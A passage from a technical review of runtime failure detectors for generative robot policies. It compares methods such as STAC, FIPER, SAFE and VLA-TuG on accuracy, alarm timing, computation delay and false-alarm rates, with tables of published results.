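Suppose successful runs take about 30 policy calls, each call adds about 1 to the sum, and the threshold is 36. If a robot gets stuck but its policy remains perfectly consistent, the sum crosses the threshold at the 37th call. The detector correctly flags the failed run, but only because the run lasted too long, which a timer could also have detected.

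The delay also depends on when the failure begins. If the distance doubles after 10 calls, the alarm comes 14 calls later, but if it doubles after 25 calls, the alarm comes only 6 calls later, because the normal calls have already brought the total most of the way to the threshold. STAC is therefore slowest for failures that begin early. Subtracting a fixed amount from each distance and never letting the total fall below zero, as CUSUM does, would largely remove this difference.

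In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared sums over the whole run with sums over a recent window. Whole-run sums could be more accurate, but they led to much later alarms and worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted far longer than successful ones. The team concluded that such sums detect failed runs mainly by their length. In nearly all of the simulated settings that Xu and colleagues tested, STAC's average alarm came after the average successful run would have ended.

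Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of over 90% for STAC on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues used the same recorded runs but summed the distances over only the last 15 calls, and got 71%. Some of the gap may come from other differences in calibration, but some probably comes from losing information about run length. Papers on cumulative detectors should therefore include a simple timer as a baseline, especially for simulated benchmarks where every failed run continues until the time limit.

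### FIPER: two scores over a recent window

Römer and colleagues designed FIPER as a compromise. It sums scores over a window of recent policy calls, so old evidence eventually drops out, and it raises an alarm only when there are two different signs of trouble.

One score measures how unfamiliar an observation is by comparing the outputs of two networks. Both read the policy's internal summary of the camera images and robot state. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first's outputs. Their outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs.

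The other score measures the policy's uncertainty. FIPER samples a batch of action chunks, divides space into cells and counts how many of the planned hand positions fall into each cell. It then calculates the entropy, which is low if the positions cluster in a few cells and high if they are scattered. If 32 samples split evenly between one cell to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, the entropy is 1 bit, although the positions are far apart. If the samples spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. The policy can therefore have several good options without triggering an alarm.

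The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing the T-shaped block) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). To provoke failures, the tests included changes such as different block sizes, a twisted rope and a chair in an unusual starting position. FIPER learned from 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real one.

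The table gives the results for each task. Normalised detection time is the time from the start of a run to the alarm, divided by the maximum run length. It covers only failed runs in which the detector raised an alarm.

| Task | Test runs | Longest run, in policy calls | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Normalised detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 75 | 75% | 57% | 0.32 |
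| Stacking | 800 | 120 | 84% | 62% | 0.28 |
| T-shaped block | 300 | 38 | 98% | 44% | 0.32 |
| Pretzel | 20 | 70 | 100% | 70% | 0.33 |
| Chair | 20 | 22 | 100% | 93% | 0.27 |

The best results are for the real tasks, but those have only 20 test runs each.

Accumulating scores prevented many false alarms. When Römer and colleagues shortened the window to a single call, the detectors flagged most successful runs as failures and raised alarms only slightly earlier. The window lengths that worked best for FIPER across all tasks were 25 calls for one score and 50 for the other. Both are longer than any run of the chair task, so in that task FIPER adds up all the scores since the start of the run, as STAC does. But it compares the sum at each call with the sums of successful runs at the same call, so a long run doesn't automatically look worse.

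### Requiring both scores or accepting either

Römer and colleagues also tested a version that raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. With the same thresholds, this version never raises an alarm later than the one that requires both scores to cross. They tried each version with three kinds of threshold and averaged the results over the five tasks.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Normalised detection time |
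|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Set separately for each call | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Both scores | Conformal, constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Both scores | Conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Either score | Set separately for each call | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Either score | Conformal, constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
| Either score | Conformal, varying over the run | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |

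With thresholds set separately for each call, requiring both scores to cross their thresholds gives a detection time of 0.30, or 12 s in a task with a 40-second limit, and leaves 65% of successful runs undisturbed. Accepting either score gives a detection time of 0.02, or 0.8 s in the same task, but leaves only 5% undisturbed.

The alarm at 0.8 s gives almost no evidence of failure, because nearly every run triggers it. If half of all runs fail, this alarm raises the probability of failure from 50% to only 51%. An alarm that requires both scores takes 11 s longer but raises the probability to 72%. A robot that stopped for every such alarm would still interrupt about a third of its successful runs.

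The thresholds set separately for each call do not limit the false-alarm rate over a whole run. If 5% of successful runs crossed the threshold at each call, and the calls were independent, 92% of them would cross it at least once in 50 calls. Real scores are correlated, so the figure would be lower, but these thresholds still would not hold it to 5%. The two conformal thresholds account for the whole run. When an alarm requires both scores to cross their thresholds, switching to either conformal threshold prevents more than half of the false alarms, but delays the average alarm from 0.30 to at least 0.45 and misses more failures.

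Even with conformal thresholds, false-alarm rates exceeded their targets. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over targets from 1 to 10%, yet 13 to 16% of successful runs triggered an alarm when an alarm required both scores. They attribute the excess to test runs in unfamiliar conditions.

Where failures could injure people or break expensive equipment, Römer and colleagues suggest accepting an alarm from either score, and they recommend using the constant conformal threshold with this version. It detects 93% of failures, on average 8 s into the 40-second task (0.20 of its length), but also raises an alarm in 57% of successful runs. That false alarm rate might be acceptable if an alarm only slows the arm down, but probably not if a person has to restart the robot each time.

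### Scoring accuracy and speed together

A bad detector can score well on normalised detection time. A detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every run scores 0, the best possible value, and one that catches only the easiest failures may look fast because the metric excludes missed failures. Accuracy ignores delay, so a correct alarm counts the same at the last step as at any earlier one.

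Römer and colleagues therefore introduced timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit for later detections. A correct alarm earns 1 minus its normalised detection time, a missed failure earns 0, and a successful run earns 1 if it has no alarm and 0 otherwise. The final score is the mean of the average for failed runs and the average for successful ones:

timestep-wise accuracy = ½ [ true-positive rate × (1 − mean normalised detection time) + share of successes without an alarm ]

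For FIPER with both scores required, this gives ½ (0.91 × 0.70 + 0.65) = 0.64, close to the published average of 0.65. The best of the four earlier methods compared, logpZO, scored 0.60. These numbers look low partly because of the scale, on which a detector scores 0.5 if it always alarms at the first step or never alarms at all.

The measure can also penalise a perfect detector. If every failure began halfway through the maximum run length, a detector that alarmed at that moment and never raised a false alarm would score only 0.75. Another detector could score higher by alarming at the start of every failed run, before anything had gone wrong, even if it also stopped a few successful runs. Neither normalised detection time nor timestep-wise accuracy measures how long after failure onset the alarm comes.

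## Delay from computation and the control loop

A single image is enough to detect some failures. Even then, the alarm can come half a second late, because the image has to reach the computer and the policy may not run again until the current action chunk ends. Engineers can cut much of this delay by rearranging the software or buying faster hardware.

### From camera to alarm

Suppose a robot's gripper is moving at 0.25 m/s when someone puts a mug in its path. The camera records 30 frames per second, and the detector reads the policy's activations. As in the simulation by Podolinsky and colleagues, the arm executes 8 actions from each policy call at 20 actions per second, so a new call starts every 400 ms.

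The table lists the delays between the disturbance and the alarm. The policy and detector times also come from Podolinsky and colleagues. The 30 ms for exposing, transferring and preparing the image is an assumption, and the 2 ms for the alarm message is one update cycle of a UR10e's controller.

| Wait | Shortest | Longest | Gripper's movement in the longest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next camera frame | 0 ms | 33 ms | 0.8 cm |
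| Exposure, transfer and preparation | 30 ms | 30 ms | 0.8 cm |
| Next policy call | 0 ms | 400 ms | 10 cm |
| Policy call | 54 ms | 54 ms | 1.4 cm |
| Detector | 0.12 ms | 0.12 ms | Almost none |
| Alarm message | 0 ms | 2 ms | Almost none |
| Total | 84 ms | 520 ms | 13 cm |

If the mug appears at a random moment, the average delay is about 0.3 s. In the longest case, the wait for the next policy call is 400 ms, over three quarters of the total delay. During that wait, the detector cannot detect the mug, and the gripper travels 10 cm. A person's reaching arm would travel 80 cm in the same time, at the speed of 2 m/s that ISO 13855 assumes.

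Longer chunks extend the time a robot moves without new observations. A robot that executed all 50 actions of a one-second chunk would move 25 cm between calls. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running VLAs on different computers, notes that executing more actions per call spreads the computation over more motion but delays feedback.

The detector's score arrives before the new chunk starts, so the robot can reject that chunk, but the previous one has already run unchecked.

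### Calling the policy while the arm moves

The schedule of policy calls determines how long the detector is blind. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, compare three schedules:

- In synchronous execution, the arm carries out its actions and then holds still while the policy computes the next chunk.
- In lazy asynchronous execution, the policy starts computing early enough for the new chunk to be ready just as the current one ends.
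- In continuous asynchronous execution, each policy call starts as soon as the previous one finishes. The arm switches to every new chunk on arrival and skips the actions whose time has already passed.

Suppose the arm executes each chunk for a time *E* and a policy call takes a time *c*. The longest wait for a score that reflects a new disturbance is then

synchronous: *E* + 2*c*

lazy: *E* + *c*

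continuous: 2*c*

The synchronous schedule is the slowest because a disturbance can occur just after the policy has taken its image. The detector then has to wait for that call to finish, the arm to carry out the chunk, and the next call.

The table gives these waits for *E* = 400 ms, excluding delays from the camera and the alarm message. The first column uses the 54 ms call described above. The other two use latencies that Wen and colleagues report for π0.5, a successor to π0. The second column is for a Jetson AGX Thor, which is small enough to mount on the robot, and the third is for a data-centre graphics card reached over a slow cloud connection.

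| Schedule | 54 ms call | 73 ms call (Jetson AGX Thor) | 218 ms call (slow cloud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 508 ms | 546 ms | 836 ms |
| Lazy | 454 ms | 473 ms | 618 ms |
| Continuous | 108 ms | 146 ms | 436 ms |

Lazy execution removes the pauses, but the detector still goes almost as long between scores. Wen and colleagues show that the images guiding the arm's motion are also, on average, just as old as in synchronous execution. Continuous execution shortens the gap between scores considerably if the policy is fast. With a 54 ms call, the gripper moves at most 2.7 cm before the next score, compared with 11 cm in lazy execution.

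Continuous execution keeps a graphics card constantly busy, which may be impossible if several robots share it. Wen and colleagues consider a shared server that responds in 43 ms but accepts only five calls per second from each robot. The calls are at least 200 ms apart, so the longest wait is 243 ms. Frequent switches between chunks can also make the motion less smooth. A detector that adds up scores over the whole run, such as STAC, would need a new threshold because it would add more scores per second.

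Slow policy calls also cause failures. Wen and colleagues had π0.5 place a bowl on a simulated plate that moved at 0.1 m/s. With synchronous execution, adding 100 ms of latency cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. A slow computer therefore makes failures more frequent and also delays the alarms that report them.

*vla.cpp* reports that, in tests on a UR10e, the robot spent 8% of its time waiting for the policy on the fastest setup and 73% on the slowest. An arm that stays still while it waits is unlikely to hit anyone, but a glass can keep slipping from its gripper.

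### What detectors cost to run

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, timed several detectors on one A800, a data-centre graphics card, with π0.5 as the policy. Their own system combines a detector that scores the current camera images with a predictor that estimates the risk of the chunk the policy has just proposed. The table lists some of the mean runtimes. The last column excludes the time for the policy call, which the robot has to make anyway.

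| Method | What it uses | Mean runtime | Includes the policy call? | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | | 67.1 ms | | |
| ReAP's detector | Camera images | 9.7 ms | No | 9.7 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | The policy's activations | 67.0 ms | Yes | About 0 ms |
| ReAP's predictor | Camera images and the proposed chunk | 81.2 ms | Yes | 14.1 ms |
| STAC | Many sampled chunks | 223.9 ms | Yes | 157 ms |
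| FIPER | Novelty of the observation and many sampled chunks | 224.7 ms | Yes | 158 ms |
| Diff-DAgger | The policy's training objective, as a measure of uncertainty | 775.5 ms | Yes | 708 ms |

Reading activations adds almost no delay because the policy has already computed them. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe adds 0.12 ms on a GPU and 0.9 ms on a CPU. *Progress Probes* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.03 ms for an even simpler probe that estimates how far the task has progressed. If the policy runs every 400 ms, the difference between 0.12 and 0.03 ms is irrelevant.

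Other detectors that use activations can be slow. Podolinsky and colleagues also tested one that compares each new set of activations with those stored from training runs. It took 13 ms on a graphics card but 369 ms on an ordinary processor, almost the whole 400 ms between policy calls.

Published runtimes are hard to compare because they don't all cover the same steps. STAC takes 0.40 ms according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, 21.3 ms according to Podolinsky and colleagues, and 224 ms in the ReAP benchmark. Hardware differences are unlikely to explain this 560-fold range. The lowest figure presumably covers only comparing chunks the policy has already sampled, while the highest includes the policy call and the sampling.

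Detection delay includes the whole time from image to score, and the final classifier may account for little of it. *Foresight* (2026) describes a detector that uses a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned actions. The classifier takes 0.08 ms, but the world model takes 183 ms to produce the classifier's input, even on an H200, a very fast data-centre GPU.

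A detector that works directly on camera images doesn't have to wait for the policy. At 30 frames per second, ReAP's detector would produce a score at most 43 ms after a disturbance, not counting image transfer. The gripper would move 1.1 cm in that time. But scoring every frame would use about 29% of the A800's time, so the detector and the policy could slow each other down if they shared that GPU. The alarm would also have to interrupt the current chunk, or the robot would lose most of the time gained.

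### Vision-language models and slower hardware

Vision-language models can recognise failures that simpler detectors miss, such as putting an object neatly in the wrong place, but they take longer to respond. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters that estimates task progress from video. Each evaluation of ten frames took 550 ms on an RTX A6000 workstation graphics card. If a new evaluation starts as soon as the last one ends, a sudden failure can take up to 1.1 s to trigger an alarm, during which the gripper would move 28 cm.

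Large models in the cloud can be much slower. In 2024, Agia and colleagues measured a mean response time of 14 s for GPT-4o, which gives a delay of up to 28 s by the same calculation. Sending a new query every second, without waiting for the previous answer, would cut this to 15 s. The delay can't go below 14 s, because each answer describes the scene at the time the query was sent. Even a faster remote model that writes out its reasoning is a poor choice for detecting a collision.

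Even an activation-based detector can be slow on a small on-board computer. Jung and colleagues measured policy calls of 0.3 to 2.6 s on a Jetson AGX Orin. With calls that long, the longest wait for a score would be 0.6 to 5.2 s, even with continuous execution. The newer Jetson AGX Thor needs 73 ms for π0.5, but the policies and software also differ, so the hardware may not account for the whole improvement.

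A remote computer can be faster still. Wen and colleagues estimate π0.5's latency at 38 ms on a desktop RTX 4090 reached over WiFi and 43 ms on a data-centre H100 reached over 5G. These estimates combine measured computing times with assumed network delays, and a real connection may occasionally stall for much longer.

Some policies are designed to tolerate such delays. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a policy that runs its large language backbone on a remote computer and its image encoder and action network next to the robot. With an extra second of round-trip delay, it still put a toy bear in a box in 8 of 10 trials, and in 7 of 10 when the target was moved during the reach. But a detector that read the remote backbone would receive its information about a second late, so for quick alarms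 it would have to read the part of the policy that runs near the robot.

### A quick check before a slow one

A robot can run a fast check continuously and run a slower model only when something looks wrong. *ROBOBRIDGE* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses this design. A small model checks the robot's progress about five times per second, alongside the control loop. To save time, it returns only a verdict and a confidence score, without any reasoning. If it reports a failure with high confidence, the robot halts. Claude Opus 4.6 then looks for the cause and chooses a recovery, which ranges from retrying the last movement to examining the scene again and making a new plan.

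The robot stops before the diagnosis, so a slow diagnosis lengthens the task without delaying the stop. A smaller, faster model would shorten the pause but might not diagnose failures well enough. On simulated kitchen tasks, monitoring raised the success rate from 6.6% to 14.7% with Opus 4.6, but the rate stayed at 6.3% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model also planned the task, so the comparison does not isolate diagnosis.

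The slow model can also filter out false alarms. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) describes a system by Rolland and colleagues in which a detector flags an unusual image and marks the unusual region. A vision-language model then decides whether the change is harmless. If the robot keeps moving until the answer arrives, the model's response time adds to the detection delay. At 0.25 m/s, the gripper travels another 14 cm during a 550 ms check and 3.5 m during a 14 s one.

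Stopping at the first suspicion avoids this, but it also pauses the robot during successful runs. If each of these runs triggers at most one suspicion, the average pause is the share of runs with a false suspicion multiplied by the slow model's response time. The most sensitive version of FIPER that Römer and colleagues recommend raises an alarm in 57% of successful runs. Excluding the time to brake and restart, a 14 s check after each alarm would add 8 s to the average successful run, whereas a 550 ms check would add 0.3 s. A fast second check therefore makes a very sensitive first one practical, provided the second can reliably recognise false alarms and standing still is safe.

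Sentinel uses neither approach. Its fast and slow detectors run side by side, so neither has to wait for the other.

Schneider and colleagues avoid the slow step by using vision-language models only before deployment. The models use successful demonstrations to rank pairs of objects, such as the gripper and the cup, by how much they matter at each stage of the task. The policy learns to predict these rankings itself, and an unusual relationship between two objects triggers an alarm only if it matters at that moment. In 178 runs on a real robot, this filter cut false alarms from 69.8% to 11.6% of successful runs. It also suppressed many correct alarms, which reduced the share of failures detected from 85.9% to 58.5%.

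### Why mean latency is the wrong figure

An early experiment on a small wheeled robot shows the danger of relying on typical runtimes. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) drove the robot towards an obstacle 40 times. A detector running on the robot's Raspberry Pi was supposed to stop the robot when the camera image looked unusual enough.

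In all five runs where the robot hit the obstacle, the camera had captured an image before the collision that scored above the threshold, but the score came too late. Sending images and motor commands took negligible time. The detector's median runtime was 0.542 s, but its last execution before each collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 s.

The delay can be longer than a single run because the detector does not process new images during a run. Before one collision, its last two runs took 1.20 and 1.33 s. If the obstacle had become recognisable just after the first of these runs began, the alarm would have come about 2.5 s later.

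Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, later tried a faster computer with a real-time version of Linux. The detector they chose took 53 ms on average when running alone. When it shared the computer with lane-following and object-detection software, they could say only that it always responded within 800 ms, 15 times its average when alone. This was still fast enough to stop the robot in their demonstration. They attribute the worst slowdown, which was in the object detector, to an overloaded processor and a lack of memory.

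Benchmarks of robot detectors usually don't test them on a computer that is also running the policy, the cameras and the network connection. *Foresight* reports the average of 100 runs after 10 warm-up runs, and the time for its world model varied by only about 0.1 ms. The ReAP figures are also means. These averages are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show the longest delay under that shared load.

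Even rare delays happen often enough to matter. If the policy runs every 400 ms and one call in 1,000 is very slow, a slow call occurs about every seven minutes. It does harm only if it coincides with a failure, but the two may share a cause. A cluttered scene, for example, could make the policy fail and also slow the computer by giving it more objects to track.

For the timing condition, an engineer needs to know the longest possible delay, which is the sum of the longest times for each step from the camera to the arm's controller. The longest delay seen in testing is not enough, because a longer one may occur later. To guarantee a limit, the detector needs reserved memory and computing time, an operating system that schedules it before less urgent programs, and a fixed amount of work per image. A language model that writes an explanation before its verdict doesn't meet the last requirement,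 because explanations vary in length.

A watchdog timer is often more practical. With one, the arm's controller triggers the fallback if it receives no fresh score by a set deadline. This limits the delay even if the detector crashes or the network fails. Each score must include the time its camera image was taken, or the controller could treat an old score as new.

However, every missed deadline then causes a false alarm. If one call in 1,000 were slow, the robot would stop unnecessarily about every seven minutes. A later deadline prevents some of these stops but lets the robot move longer without a valid score.

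### When computing time matters most

Suppose a detector produces a score at intervals of *P*, takes a time *c* to compute each one, and needs *n* of them to recognise a failure. If it can process every score before the next is due, the longest delay is about

*nP* + *c*

The table applies this to the ReAP runtimes, with a camera that takes 30 frames per second and a policy that runs every 400 ms. The last column uses the 16 scores that a faint signal required in the previous section. Diff-DAgger takes too long to score every policy call, so its figures are based on scoring every second call.

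| Detector | Time between scores | Computing time | Delay if one score is enough | Delay if it needs 16 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP's detector | 33 ms | 10 ms | 43 ms | At least 0.5 s |
| SAFE-MLP | 400 ms | 67 ms | 467 ms | 6.5 s |
| FIPER | 400 ms | 225 ms | 625 ms | 6.6 s |
| Diff-DAgger | 800 ms | 776 ms | 1.6 s | 13.6 s |

The camera-based detector would probably need more than 16 scores for a faint signal, because neighbouring frames are so similar.

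When the signal is faint, most of the delay comes from gathering evidence. Computation accounts for only 1% of SAFE-MLP's 6.5 s delay and 3% of FIPER's 6.6 s delay, so a faster graphics card would hardly shorten either. Diff-DAgger is an exception, because its long computation time also halves the number of scores it can produce.

For a sudden, obvious failure, most of SAFE-MLP's delay is the wait for the next policy call. Computation becomes the main source of delay for vision-language models, detectors that sample many chunks, and policies that run on slow on-board computers. For example, the wheeled robot's detector needed only one image but took too long to process it.

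Computation may also make up a larger share of the delay on real robots than in simulation. Podolinsky and colleagues report that running the policy and probe took about a seventh of the time between calls in simulation but about half on their real robot.

Scoring camera images between policy calls is probably the most useful change for many arms. Under the table's assumptions, it brings the alarm for an obvious failure forward by up to 0.42 s, or 11 cm of movement at 0.25 m/s. It doesn't help with failures that are detectable only from the policy's activations or planned actions, because new ones aren't available until the next call.

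## How early alarms fire in tests

Learned detectors often raise an alarm before a task has visibly failed, sometimes long before. But the settings that give the longest warning also interrupt many successful runs. None of the tests in this section measured whether an alarm prevented an injury or a breakage. The results are hard to compare because each study measures alarm times from a different moment, such as the start of the run, a labelled failure or an estimated point of no return.

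### Average alarm times

The detector in *SAFE* reads the activations in the last layer of a VLA. It has two versions: SAFE-LSTM, a small recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, and SAFE-MLP, which scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Both are trained on several tasks, with every step of a failed run labeled as a failure. On simulated tasks not used in training, SAFE-MLP reached an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

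The designers measured speed by varying the threshold and plotting accuracy against the average alarm time, as a fraction of the run's length. This average counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run, unlike the normalised detection time used for FIPER.

SAFE's designers compared its alarm times with the failure times their annotators had marked, and concluded that it can detect failures early in a run, potentially before they happen. But averages can't show how often the alarm comes before the failure. If every run failed halfway through, and the alarm came at 10% of the run in half of them and at 70% in the other half, the average alarm time would be 40%, before the failure, even though half of the alarms came after it.

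The designers also tested SAFE on 13 tasks with a real Franka arm. They illustrate two failed runs, and in both the alarm came after the failure. In one, the policy had already frozen, which did no harm, and in the other, the object had already slipped out of the gripper.

Labelling every step of a failed run as failure mislabels a lot of normal motion. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* by training on two looser requirements. A failed run's highest score must exceed a successful run's highest score, and scores within a failed run must be higher after their sharpest jump than before it. On unseen simulated tasks with OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter open VLA, this method reached 83% balanced accuracy, compared with 78% for SAFE-MLP. On a real xArm 6, it raised accuracy on unseen tasks from 80% to 91% for handling cubes and from 88% to 97% for kitchen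 work.

In one simulated run, the score jumped when a book began to slip from the gripper and peaked when the robot dropped it. An alarm at the jump might leave time to tighten the grip. But Park and colleagues compare alarm times with the start of failures mainly through averages, so their accuracy figures don't show how often such an alarm would come in time.

### Alarms before the labelled failure

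Podolinsky and colleagues measure alarm timing separately, using an early true-positive rate: the share of failed runs in which the first alarm comes at or before the labelled failure time. They collected 3,180 simulated runs, of which 1,537 failed, and 399 runs on a real Kinova arm, of which 254 failed. They used a Gemini model to estimate each failure time from the video and then refine the estimate on a slowed-down clip.

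Podolinsky and colleagues' detector, VLA-TuG, is a recurrent network that reads the VLA's activations at each policy call. It differs from SAFE mainly in its training. Recordings of failed runs continue after the mistake and show its result, such as an empty gripper moving towards a plate. A detector that learns from those images may become good at recognising failures that have already happened but poor at predicting them. The researchers therefore cut each failed run at its labelled failure time and train the detector to give a high score at every earlier step.

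The score used to compare detectors is the early true-positive rate, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that picked runs at random and raised an alarm at the first step would score 20%. In a test on types of action missing from its training data, VLA-TuG scored 39% with the new labels, 22% with labels that marked every step of a failed run as a failure, and 17% with labels that marked the last 2.4 seconds before the failure and everything after it. On a smaller set of simulated tasks, the choice of labels made much less difference.

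The new labels mark even the first image of a failed run as a warning sign, although the robot may not have made a mistake yet. The detector could therefore get some of its score by learning which tasks and starting positions are difficult. Recognizing these would help an operator decide whether to start the robot, but it would not help them decide when to stop it.

The table compares VLA-TuG with SAFE-LSTM. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten long simulated household tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues made some of them harder by blocking part of the camera's view. LIBERO-X is a larger set with more variation. GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, also controlled the robot in the LIBERO-X and real-arm tests.

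| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE-LSTM, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 with π0.5 | 75.1% | 47.9% | 34.9% |
| LIBERO-10 with GR00T | 70.5% | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new types of action | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Real arm | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

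VLA-TuG's score drops by 20 to 29 percentage points on new tasks. On the real arm, both detectors score only slightly above the 20% expected from random early alarms. The real-arm results are noisy because each experiment had only 12 to 14 successful runs for setting the threshold, but they give little reason to trust either detector on a new task.

The joint thresholds of Podolinsky and colleagues, described earlier, limit both false alarms and missed failures. The next table gives the highest early true-positive rate that these thresholds could guarantee in at least half of the 14 LIBERO-X experiments. The other columns give the average results in the experiments where the method returned a threshold.

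| Limit on false alarms | Guaranteed early detection | False alarms, familiar tasks | Early detection, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Early detection, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 5.3% | 39.2% | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 35% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| 30% | 45% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 65% | 31.1% | 84.5% | 59.2% | 77.6% |

With a 10% limit on false alarms, the method could not guarantee even 10% early detection in half of the experiments. The guarantees are much weaker than the actual results on familiar tasks, partly because each experiment had only 158 to 209 runs for choosing the threshold. The guarantees also don't formally apply to new tasks, where the average false-alarm rate in the last row exceeds its limit.

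These figures don't measure lead time, the time between an alarm and the failure. On the real arm, an alarm one policy call before the failure counts as early but leaves only 0.12 seconds, while the UR5 in the earlier safety-distance example needed 0.23 seconds to react and stop.

Podolinsky and colleagues moved every failure time two seconds later, which shows how many alarms had narrowly missed the deadline. VLA-TuG's score on new LIBERO-X tasks rose by only about 2 points, so it seldom raised an alarm just after the failure. The score of STAC, which checks whether successive action chunks agree, rose by 17 points on new LIBERO-10 tasks with π0.5, so many of its alarms evidently came within two seconds after the failure. An alarm that late is soon enough if the arm has stalled, but not if the robot has dropped a glass.

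VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which could help the robot choose a fallback. At the first alarm on new LIBERO-X tasks, its prediction was correct 25.5% of the time, with each type weighted equally, compared with 14.3% for always predicting the most common type. That is too unreliable to be the only basis for choosing between tightening the grip and backing away.

### Alarms before the point of no return

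Rogers and colleagues measured lead time against the point where the policy could no longer recover. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10 and saved the simulator's full state during each run. The policy succeeded in 51.6% of the runs, and the rest reached the 520-step limit. The team then applied the restart test described earlier to 51 failed runs held out from the detector's training data.

It restored states mostly from around the alarm and around sudden rises in the predicted chance of failure, and let the policy continue from each one four times. OpenVLA normally picks its most probable action, which would only repeat the original failure, so in the reruns it sampled actions according to their probabilities. With four reruns per state, a state meets the 10% limit that defines the point of no return only if every rerun fails. Restoring the state is enough because OpenVLA uses only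 the current image and the instruction, and keeps no memory of earlier steps.

The detector averaged activations over the last 40 steps and estimated the probability that the run would fail. It raised an alarm when this probability reached the threshold twice in a row. The lead times in the table are medians and cover only alarms that came before the point of no return.

| Threshold | False alarms | Failures with an alarm in time | Median lead |
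|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Rogers and colleagues report lead times only in steps. If their simulator ran at 20 steps per second, as in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, a 70-step lead would be 3.5 seconds, plenty of time to stop an arm.

False alarms are the bigger problem. OpenVLA failed in almost half of these runs, but a policy good enough to deploy would fail far less often. If it failed in 50 of 1,000 runs, the highest threshold would give about 17 timely alarms and 133 false ones, or about 8 false alarms for each timely one. The lowest threshold would give about 44 timely alarms and 608 false ones, or about 14 false alarms for each timely one.

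The point of no return is a rough estimate. If the policy still had a 25% chance of success from a given state, all four reruns would fail 32% of the time. In one run, the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but the random actions in the reruns sometimes shook it free, which pushed the estimated point of no return later. While the robot was carrying an object, the same randomness made drops more likely, which could make the estimate too early.

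It's also unclear how much the detector learned about the run itself rather than the task. Using only data from before the point of no return, it separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. But success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting away a book. These published rates imply that a predictor given only the task would reach an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 runs. The two figures come from different sets of runs, so the comparison is rough. Still, some of the longest lead times may just mean that the detector recognised a difficult task.

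Short spikes in the detector's predicted chance of failure usually came too late, with 83% occurring after the estimated chance of recovery had fallen to 10% or less. The gradual rise before the spikes was more informative, which suggests that this detector is better suited to failures that develop slowly.

### Long leads from weak detectors

A long lead time can also be a sign of a bad detector, as Mahato and Ren's results show. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear classifier on the policy's activations to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed runs, it separated the last 15 of these steps from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972.

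The classifier may have scored that well partly by recognising familiar runs, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the camera image shifted, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

A score with a high AUROC can still raise many false warnings, because the steps just before a failure are rare. Suppose a failed run lasts 400 steps and 16 of them are in the window before the failure. If the score exceeds the threshold at 5% of the other 384 steps, it flags about 19 steps wrongly, more than the 16 it could flag correctly.

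With a practical threshold, the same classifier gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps in undisturbed runs would exceed it, and those steps were spread over several warnings. A conformal threshold would instead have limited the share of runs with a warning. Many undisturbed runs failed, so some of the warnings may have been correct, and the 3.32 is not a false-alarm rate in the usual sense.

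Mahato and Ren also measured lead times with the camera partly covered. During each warning, the robot paused for a few steps and then continued. The table compares classifiers that read different layers of the network. The "average difference" method scores how far the activations lie along the line from the average successful run to the average failed one.

| Method and layer | AUROC | Lead before the logged failure | Warnings per run |
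|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, layer 10 | 0.572 | 430 steps | Not reported |
| Average difference, layer 8 | 0.604 | 405 steps | 6.99 |
| Average difference, layer 16 | 0.612 | 375 steps | 6.48 |
| Linear classifier, layer 10 | 0.557 | 335 steps | 3.28 |
| Linear classifier, layer 16 | 0.815 | 182 steps | 10.02 |
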